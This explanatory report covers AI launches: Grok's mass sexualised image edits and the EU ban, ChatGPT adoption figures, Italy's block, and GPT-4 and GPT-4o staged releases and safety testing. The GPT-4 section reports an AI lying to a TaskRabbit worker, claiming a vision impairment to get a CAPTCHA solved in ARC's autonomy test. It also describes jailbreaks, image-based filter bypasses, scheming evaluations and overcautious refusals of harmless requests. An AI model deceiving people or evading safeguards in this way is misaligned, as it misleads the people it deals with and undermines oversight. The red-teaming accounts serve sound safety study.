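| Date | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Musk promotes the edit button | 0 |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk shares Grok's edited pictures, and requests surge | 6 |
| 5 January 2026 | AI Forensics publishes a measurement of the abuse | 11 |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limits image generation to paying users | 14–15 |
| 14 January 2026 | X restricts edits that undress real people | 20 |
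| 22 January 2026 | Two estimates of the total appear | 28 |
| 2 December 2026 | An EU ban starts to apply | 342 |

AI Forensics, a European research group, collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Another AI model did most of the classifying, though Bouchaud checked a sample of 100 by hand. He also found that 97.5% of the replies on X that called on Grok came from someone other than the original poster. Most of these replies did not involve images, but they show how routinely people brought Grok into other people's conversations.

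Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000 over a slightly longer period. Its figure was higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

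The CCDH's estimate that 23,338 of the images sexualised children is based on 101 cases in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the AI tool that sorted the images may also have made mistakes. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, the CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its total of 3 million sexualised images includes pictures that Grok made from text alone as well as edits of real photographs. Nobody has a good count of the images made without consent, but even a small fraction of the total would mean a great many victims.

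People had been able to alter photographs with AI at home for more than three years, and websites for making sexual fakes had existed for longer. Users of those websites had to find one, upload a picture and then find somewhere to share the result, whereas X had the pictures, the tool and the audience in one place. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to researchers whom Conger and colleagues cite. Grok posted more sexualised images than that on an average day in early January, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because videos take more work than pictures.

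The timing also suggests that publicity mattered more than the button. Grok was already posting about 35,000 images a day before New Year's Eve, some of them before the button existed. The daily number rose 14-fold only after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it.

xAI could have anticipated the problem. OpenAI had published its testers' warning about turning harmless uploads into erotic fakes a year earlier, and the requests that worked on Grok needed no ingenuity. Many were as simple as asking it to put a woman in a bikini. A few hours of testing would have revealed this, though only if someone had the authority to delay the launch.

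X's first response, announced on 9 January, was to limit Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This shut out the vast majority of users, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, and the number of images fell sharply. After authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, X also stopped its Grok account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. That change did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On 7 April X brought back editing by text prompt as part of a photo editor for people writing their own posts (Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* (2026)).

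### The European ban

A new EU rule took longer, taking effect 342 days after Musk promoted the button and 331 days after AI Forensics published its figures. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The deadline was settled by 24 June, when Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) described it, so companies had more than five months to prepare.

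The EU took longer to act than the time since Grok suggests. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that sexual deepfake tools had been spreading since 2017 and that campaigners had waited years for a ban. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said he had wanted to target the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. Grok gave lawmakers an example too large to easily ignore, but the dates don't show whether the ban would have come without it.

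The ban applies to people who use these systems as well as to the companies that provide them. Companies offering image or video editors must filter content, block prohibited requests and review reports of abuse (UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*). Breaking the rules can cost a company €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go to court. On the ban's first day, the European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

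It is unclear how much of the Grok episode the ban would have covered, because it concerns images of intimate body parts or sexually explicit acts, and much of what Grok produced showed women in bikinis or underwear. The Commission's guidelines on how to apply the ban were still a draft when it took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Enforcement may also be uneven, because some national authorities may lack the legal powers they need. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies into better safeguards. The law also forbids people from making these images at home on an open model with the filter off, but no company is involved to stop them, and the authorities would first have to find out.

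## ChatGPT: how fast people and firms took it up

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and five days later Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it had a million users. Unlike Grok's edit button, which reached people already on X, ChatGPT had no ready-made audience at launch. OpenAI called the release a research preview, made it free and asked for feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses.

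### A familiar model in a chat window

Little of the technology was new. Developers could already pay to use models closely related to ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 through the API. Business Standard's headline reflected this: *OpenAI announces dialogue-based AI chat interface based on GPT-3 'ChatGPT'*.

The chat window mattered because it made the model easier to use. Through the API, the model had no access to earlier requests unless the developer's program included them. ChatGPT's software automatically sent the earlier part of the conversation with each new message, so a user who disliked an answer could type "make it shorter" and get a shorter one without learning how to write a good prompt.

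Other companies also had chatbots, and OpenAI was ahead mainly in making its own available to everyone. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* that DeepMind had decided not to release its chatbot, Sparrow, for safety reasons, and that Google was still trying out LaMDA in a test environment.

Users didn't have to buy anything to try ChatGPT. Personal computers were expensive in the 1980s, and getting online in the 1990s required a modem and a subscription. By 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, so most had already paid for the equipment and connection they needed.

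Students took up generative AI especially fast. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, analysed answers from 634 students at Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont, in the winter of 2024–25. They found that 82.5% used generative AI for their studies, up from less than 10% before spring 2023. The 82.5% includes 23.5% who used it only a few times a semester. Contractor and Reyes attribute the fast uptake to low cost, the devices students already owned, and the convenience of having a proofreader, homework helper and summariser in one place.

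### Where "100 million in two months" comes from

| Date | ChatGPT users | What the number counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million | Users since launch | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly users | UBS, an investment bank |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | Over 300 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | 700 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
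| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | OpenAI |

UBS analysts produced the most famous of these numbers, the only one that didn't come from OpenAI. In early 2023, they used Similarweb's website-traffic data to estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after its launch. They said no consumer app had ever grown so fast. By their count, TikTok had taken nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram about two and a half years.

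By mid-March, Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023) was stating both the 100 million estimate and the record as facts, without mentioning UBS. Traffic data measure visits, and estimating the number of people from them takes some guesswork because one person may use a phone at home and a laptop at work.

I think the estimate was probably roughly right. The Pew Research Center found that 14% of American adults, or roughly 36 million people, had tried ChatGPT by March 2023, so 100 million worldwide is plausible. However, Pew asked whether people had ever used it, so the poll is weak evidence of how many did so in a particular month.

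OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023. Weekly use is a stricter measure than the one UBS used, so comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT stopped growing for ten months.

OpenAI's weekly user figures can at least be compared with each other, though no outsider audits them. Weekly users tripled in the 13 months to December 2024 and quadrupled in the next 21. The doubling time therefore lengthened from about 8 months to between 10 and 11, but the average number of users added each month rose from about 15 million to 43 million. Someone who asks for one recipe in a week counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT every day.

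### Surveys of workers and households

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) measured what share of Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI, which companies' user counts can't show. They added questions to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of that age group. About 5,000 people answered in each of the two main waves in 2024.

The respondents belong to a commercial panel and are paid a small amount, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match the government's main labour survey and looked for outside checks. Pew, which drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year, when one would expect use to have grown a little.

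The survey may also have undercounted users. A quarter of respondents said they had never heard of generative AI, and the survey skipped the remaining questions for them. Some of them may have used it inside a search engine or an office program without knowing the name.

In the latest survey wave, from the second quarter of 2026, 61.8% of working-age adults used generative AI for any purpose, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, shows that 45.2% of employed adults used it on the job.

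Bick and colleagues copied the wording of questions that the government began asking about computers in 1984 to compare the technologies. For each technology, they counted time from the launch of what they considered the first mass-market product.

| Technology | Clock starts | Use at work | Use for any purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981, the IBM PC | 25% after 3 years | 20% after 3 years, 70% after 22 |
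| Internet | April 1995, opening to commercial traffic | No separate figure | 20% after 2 years, 60% after 7 |
| Generative AI | November 2022, ChatGPT | 41% after 3 years | 56% after 3 years, 62% after 3½ |

On these dates, generative AI has spread about twice as fast as the internet, but the result depends heavily on the dates chosen. OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API to the first customers in June 2020. Counting from then, generative AI took almost six years to reach 62%, only about a year less than the internet. ChatGPT is a fairer starting point because few members of the public could use that API. But the dates for the internet and the PC also leave out earlier use. People had been using the internet for many years before 1995, and three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, four years before the IBM PC.

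The survey estimates have also changed. The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimated that 39.6% of adults used generative AI in late 2024 and that it had spread at work "as fast as" the computer. The version published in *Management Science* in 2026 puts use in late 2024 at 45% and describes adoption at work as faster than the computer's. The revision equals about six months of growth in the survey, so small differences between technologies deserve little weight.

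In *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, Watanabe (2026) avoided the problem of start dates by comparing the two technologies in years when similar shares of a country's population used them. In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, about the same share as used the internet in 2003. The gap in use between people with high and low levels of education was 56 percentage points for the internet in 2003 and 30 for generative AI in 2025.

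Watanabe could compare generative AI with the internet in 16 of 35 European countries. In 15 of them, the gap in use between people with high and low education was smaller for generative AI. The typical gap was 29 percentage points, compared with 56 for the internet. Part of this difference may come from the rise in education levels since the 2000s, because two checks that accounted for education more directly found a difference of only 10 to 11 points. The ratio of high-education to low-education use also fell in most countries, but this result did not hold in some of the checks. The countries that took up the internet earliest, including Germany, France and Sweden, are missing because internet use there was already too high to compare when their records began. The study is a single-author preprint, with no analysis plan published in advance.

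### Why 18% of firms can employ most workers

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample is 1.2 million businesses, of which around 20,000 answered each round at the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 18% of firms were using AI by then.

The Census Bureau changed its survey question on AI use in November 2025, so its figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. It had asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI "in any of its business functions", which includes a bookkeeper who uses ChatGPT to write emails. Going by Allen's numbers, less than 10% of firms used AI in September 2025, so the reported rate seems to have nearly doubled in about three months. Among manufacturers, the reported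 rate rose by 159% between the old series and the new one.

The earlier series doesn't have this problem. Under the old wording, the share rose from a low level by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. Joining the two series would be a mistake, because nobody can tell how much of the autumn's increase was real.

Even under the new wording, the Census figure looks low beside the surveys of workers. Allen collected several estimates from late 2025:

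| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day in the previous week | 12% |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses some form of AI | 78% |

These numbers hardly conflict. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest 0.9% of firms employ more than half of all workers. Suppose a town has nine shops with one worker each and a factory with 91. If only the factory uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of workers are at a firm that has. Allen suggests that senior managers, who supplied the 78% and 54% figures, may also feel some pressure to report that they use AI.

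### What usage records miss

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. AI companies can look at what people typed, but only for their own customers.

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify more than a million conversations from OpenAI's records, without anyone reading them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. The study covered personal accounts but not business subscriptions or the API, so it must have missed a lot of use at work. It also can't show what people did with the answers.

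Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, examined a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use per working-age person scores 1. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. These scores may partly reflect where Claude is popular, because people in low-scoring countries could be using ChatGPT or a local product instead. The two companies' customers also differ. Programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's study, while computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the Claude sample.

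Appel and colleagues also looked at use through Anthropic's API, whereas OpenAI's study left out API use. They found that businesses handed Claude a task to complete in 77% of API uses, compared with about half of conversations in the chat app. A survey of workers could easily miss API use, since an employee may not know that a program in another department sends documents to a language model.

Chat records also contain little information about who is typing. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with a survey that asked workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupation. OpenAI's classifier put more than 15% of chats under "Edit written materials or documents", a task listed only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a contract is doing legal work,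 but the classifier labels it as editing. The three companies' records didn't agree well with each other either.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, followed browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because the data begin before ChatGPT, the economists could see what changed when a household started using it. They estimate that ChatGPT raised leisure's share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points, while total time on productive tasks stayed the same. They attribute this to people getting more done in the same time. The data don't cover phones or office computers, and they don't measure the quality of the work people did.

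Blank and colleagues found that richer and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster and that the gap was widening. This is compatible with Watanabe's result, because Watanabe asked whether the gap between education groups is smaller than it was for the internet at a similar level of use. ChatGPT use started at zero for everyone in November 2022, so any difference in speed makes the gap grow for a while.

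### Trying a tool and changing how people work

Appel and colleagues claim that AI has spread at an unprecedented speed. If adoption is measured by self-reported use, American surveys support this claim, at least in comparison with the computer and the internet.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this is the wrong measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish a person's decision to use a tool from diffusion, the slower process in which a technology spreads through an economy and organisations adapt to it. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar time, because people and institutions change slowly however quickly the models improve, and because mistakes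 in areas such as medicine have serious consequences.

They also question the comparison with the computer. It counts someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week the same as someone who spent all day at a computer in 1984, and it ignores the price. Firms bought a computer only if they expected to use it a lot, whereas anyone can try ChatGPT for free. They argue that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the computer did if adoption is measured in hours of use. Bick and colleagues accept part of this, and wrote in 2024 that similar adoption rates at work need not mean similar benefits.

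The evidence on hours mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the Bick survey, reports that workers had help from generative AI in 4.1% of all work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used it in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. If those users work average hours, generative AI helped with about 15% of their working time at the start and 16% at the end. Most of the growth therefore came from new users.

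Use is also uneven among people with the same job. Bick and colleagues' 2026 paper calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use generative AI, but at most 70% of the workers who do any given task use AI for it. In Gallup's survey from early 2026, half of American employees used AI at work, but only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Stockton in Tom's Hardware.

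The effects on pay and employment have been hard to find. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially suited to chatbots, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports average time savings of 3% and no significant change in earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The estimates rule out effects larger than 1%.

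Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, may have found part of the reason. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in mid-2025 and asked separately about time and output. People who had used generative AI in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time on average, though around half saved almost nothing. The time workers saved had almost no correlation with changes in their output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time for leisure during the working day. Workers estimated both the time saved and the change in output themselves, and people aren't very good at guessing how long a task would have taken without help.

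There are several good objections to the argument that diffusion is slow. The Danish surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, before most firms had tried agents. Agents can work for long periods while the employee does something else, so hours of use will increasingly understate how much work they do. Although Humlum and Vestergaard found no overall effect, Stanford researchers led by Erik Brynjolfsson have found signs of weaker employment among young workers in the most exposed American jobs. Their evidence is still disputed. Bick and colleagues consider chat records an unreliable way to measure exposure, and they list Brynjolfsson's work among the studies that partly relied on them.

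Shallow use may also deepen over time. In the 2026 paper, Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied generative AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs included one task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that workers put effort into learning the tool for one obviously useful task, and then find other uses for it with little extra effort.

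If the share of work hours with AI help keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it will take about 15 years to reach a quarter of all hours. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will take less than six. Less than two years of self-reported data fit either path, so nobody can yet tell from the hours how fast adoption will go. Narayanan and Kapoor would be much closer to right on the slower path.

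The comparison with 1984 can't settle the matter either. The government's survey asked whether people used a computer, and Bick and colleagues had to write new questions to measure how intensively people use AI. So the computer may have spread faster when measured in hours of use, but this is unproven. I think the claim of unprecedented speed holds for access and first use, but that nobody has shown it for changes in how people work.

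### Italy switches it off

Slow diffusion gives some regulators more time than others. A labour ministry can wait to see whether jobs change, but a privacy regulator has less time because problems can begin as soon as one person pastes a medical record into a chatbot.

The first Western regulator to act against ChatGPT was Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 20 March 2023 a software fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers. Ten days later, and 120 days after the launch, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy for the time being. It had four main objections:

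- OpenAI hadn't told people that it was collecting their data.
- It had shown no legal basis for gathering personal data on a huge scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about real people.
- OpenAI didn't check users' ages, although its terms barred children under 13.

The Garante could move quickly because it needed no new law. The EU's general data protection rules had applied since 2018, and they cover a chatbot much as they cover a shop's customer list. The regulator could also deal directly with OpenAI, which could block Italian users almost at once.

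Some programmers in Italy probably got around the block on ChatGPT. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The Italians' output on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, some people already relied on it enough to look for a way around the block.

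In April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI would have to make. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the block, with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. After a full investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine on 20 December 2024, 751 days after ChatGPT's launch. By then ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

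## GPT-4: image input and voice, released in stages

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The model could accept images as well as text, but most users could only give it text for the first six months. OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-4o in 2024, making text and image input available immediately but delaying voice. Both models ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could choose which kinds of input and output to enable for which users.

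### From the end of training to the text release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts |
| Early February 2023 | People trying Microsoft's new Bing start using an early version |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs internal adversarial tests on the launch version |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 for text and announces image input |
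| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI makes image input broadly available |

More than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare examined early versions of GPT-4 before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model. For example, an early version responded to one expert's prompt with steps for making a dangerous chemical at home. OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the launch version refused the same prompt.

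For the retraining, OpenAI used human rankings, as it had for InstructGPT, and added a score from a copy of GPT-4. The copy used a set of written rules to sort each answer into categories such as a good refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful reply. The model in training then received extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It needed both rewards because an early version had refused even to say where to buy cheap cigarettes.

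OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that these measures made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Before the extra training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but afterwards they matched much less well. Users could still defeat the safeguards with carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks.

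The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them. Another tester connected it to tools for searching the chemistry literature, planning syntheses and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were on sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier had recognised a genuine researcher or made a mistake.

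OpenAI also asked skilled forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce the risk of a race. OpenAI said concern about a race was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work.

### ARC's test of autonomy

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, given a cloud computer, a little money and access to a language-model API, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open model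 on a new server and hiding the program's traces.

In the best-known example, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

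This was only one step of one task, and ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. But ARC couldn't train the model further for the tasks, and it never had the final version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own training.

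### The early version in Bing

On the day GPT-4 was released, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing search engine already ran on the model. GeekWire quoted Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that preview users had been using an "early version" for five weeks. Engadget's *Microsoft confirms Bing runs on the new GPT-4 model* also gives five weeks, but Windows Central's *GPT-4 was just announced* gives six when quoting the statement. Five weeks fits better because Microsoft had presented the new Bing on 7 February.

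Members of the public were therefore using a form of GPT-4 about a month before OpenAI's internal tests of the launch version on 10 March. GeekWire noted that the chatbot sometimes argued with users, which Microsoft had tried to stop. The two companies gained experience with real users through Bing, but those users were using an early model customised for search.

### Why "eight months of safety work" is misleading

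A little more than seven months passed between August 2022 and March 2023, and OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated revision. The company's own staff did much of this work, such as retraining the model, building filters and setting up systems to detect misuse.

OpenAI began recruiting experts in August but didn't publish how long any of them, including ARC, had access. The published dates would be consistent with fifty people each spending a week with the model, or each spending seven months. OpenAI's own safety work began before August, because a footnote mentions tests on checkpoints from before then. The published dates may therefore understate how long OpenAI tested GPT-4 and overstate how long outsiders did.

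The experts' backgrounds also limited what they were likely to find. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English.

### Six more months for image input

In March 2023 OpenAI showed GPT-4 explaining the joke in a picture of a bulky old monitor plug attached to a modern phone. The system card published with the text release left out image input. OpenAI made image input broadly available 195 days later.

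Be My Eyes, a Danish start-up whose app connects blind people with volunteers for help with everyday tasks, received early access to GPT-4's image input. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* describes how the firm began building an automated volunteer with GPT-4. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

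The model "very confidently" told one tester about a menu item that didn't exist. Such errors became rarer and milder during the trial, but Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street. OpenAI also gave more than a thousand other testers access over three months. It studied samples of their requests from July and August to see how often they asked about identities, medical problems and CAPTCHAs.

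A user could photograph a stranger and ask who it was, so OpenAI trained the model to refuse. In OpenAI's own tests, it refused more than 98% of the time. OpenAI also blocked most questions about a person's race or age, and guesses about things a picture can't show, such as personality. These refusals made the model less useful to blind testers, many of whom wanted to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI was still working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

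Medically trained testers found that the model could answer the same question about a scan correctly one time and wrongly the next. It also confused left and right. Doctors view scans as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left, and a mistake could lead to treatment of the wrong side. OpenAI said the model was unfit for any medical use and didn't claim to have fixed these problems.

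Users could also get around the safeguards with pictures. A filter that checks typed words misses a forbidden request in a screenshot, so OpenAI added software that reads the text in an image and passes it to the filter. Requests whose separate parts were harmless, such as "how do I" followed by a picture of a knife and a picture of some people, were harder to catch. To train the model on such requests, OpenAI had GPT-4 pick out the most harmful phrases in written requests, then replaced those phrases with pictures.

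After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's tests. With the additional filters, it refused every request in a set of screenshots made from known text prompts, but people trying to defeat the filters will also use new tricks. Some problems remained at release. The model could still praise lesser-known hate groups when shown their symbols, and when a tester asked which state to move to, the answer depended on the order of the flags in the prompt.

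### GPT-4o's voice

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's voice mode used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and the third read it aloud. With GPT-4, a reply took 5.4 seconds on average, and the transcript left out the speaker's tone and any background sounds. GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in one network and can answer speech in 0.32 seconds on average, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024).

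OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image input on 13 May 2024, the day it announced the model. It held back the audio because of its "novel risks", and said it also needed time to work on technical infrastructure and make the voice easier to use.

Outside red teamers worked from early March until late June, starting about ten weeks before the announcement and finishing about six weeks after it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 people took part, speaking 45 languages between them.

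| Phase | Red teamers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, with one spoken or written request at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards, image input and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints that could also produce images, with better safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions in the iPhone app, with live speech and video |

They helped uncover problems that a text-only chatbot can't have. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unexpectedly began imitating the user's own voice. OpenAI restricted it to a few preset voices and added a filter that ends the conversation if the voice changes. The filter caught every meaningful change in OpenAI's tests, though about 4% of its alarms in English were false. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices. The released version correctly refused 98% of the time, up from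 83% for an early version.

The outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o for autonomy only after its text release, later than the equivalent tests for GPT-4. METR ran it as an agent on 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means deceiving its overseers to reach a goal. If either had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had to restrict a model that was already in public use.

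OpenAI had planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of paying subscribers in late June, but postponed it by a month. VentureBeat reported that the company wanted to improve the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". The statement quoted by OODA Loop also cites improving the user experience and preparing the infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time, so it isn't certain that safety testing explains the whole delay. Video and screen sharing had a separate schedule.

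By 8 August, 87 days after the announcement, a limited group had the voice mode. OpenAI had instructed this group's version not to sing, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music. The company planned to give all paying subscribers access in the autumn if the voice mode met its "high safety and reliability bar", as quoted by Digital Trends. That wider access began in late September.

### Why a new modality needs new tests

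GPT-4o accepts any combination of text, sound, images and video (15 possibilities) and can produce any combination of text, sound and images (7 possibilities). That gives 105 pairings of input and output, compared with one for a model that only reads and writes text. Much of the safety training carries over, so testers don't need a separate set of tests for each pairing. When OpenAI turned written test prompts into speech, GPT-4o's answers were safe 93% of the time, compared with 95% for the written versions.

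But tests converted from text can miss problems specific to speech. OpenAI converted them with a speech generator and acknowledged that the results might not cover background noise, several people talking at once or unusual intonation. In other testing, there were signs that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards. OpenAI also scored most spoken answers from transcripts, which would look normal even if the model had copied someone's voice.

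New tests can also give reassuring results. OpenAI measured how much spoken political messages changed the opinions of more than 3,800 Americans. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person. A week later, little of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A new modality can also make an earlier test out of date. In ARC's test, GPT-4 needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Image input might let a model solve CAPTCHAs itself, and OpenAI tested this ability before releasing the feature. But OpenAI reused the text model's self-replication assessment because it judged that image input did not meaningfully change the model's abilities in that area. That assessment was ARC's preliminary one, based on versions weaker than the launch model. OpenAI may have been right, but repeating ARC's tasks with image input would have provided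 better evidence.

### Releasing one modality at a time

A company that releases modalities separately can let people use the ones it has tested while it tests the rest. The first release also provides records of real use, which can guide later tests. This approach works best for risks specific to one modality, such as voice imitation, and protects less against dangerous abilities in the network that the modalities share. If GPT-4o had been good at planning cyberattacks, holding back its voice would have made little difference, because users could have typed their requests.

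OpenAI has since moved further toward separating voice from its main models. In September, Willison (2025) quoted a remark that gpt-realtime, the company's speech model for developers, had so much training data of its own that it was "not really 4o or 5". If voice is also separate from OpenAI's main models in 2026, the company can launch a new flagship without waiting for the voice tests, but the flagship's test results may be of little use in judging the voice product.

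Developers that publish a model's weights are less able to release its abilities in stages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, released in March 2025, accepts text, images, sound and video and replies in speech. Anyone who downloads it gets all these abilities at once. To release them in stages, Alibaba would have had to publish separate models.

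## LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1: how open weights spread a capability

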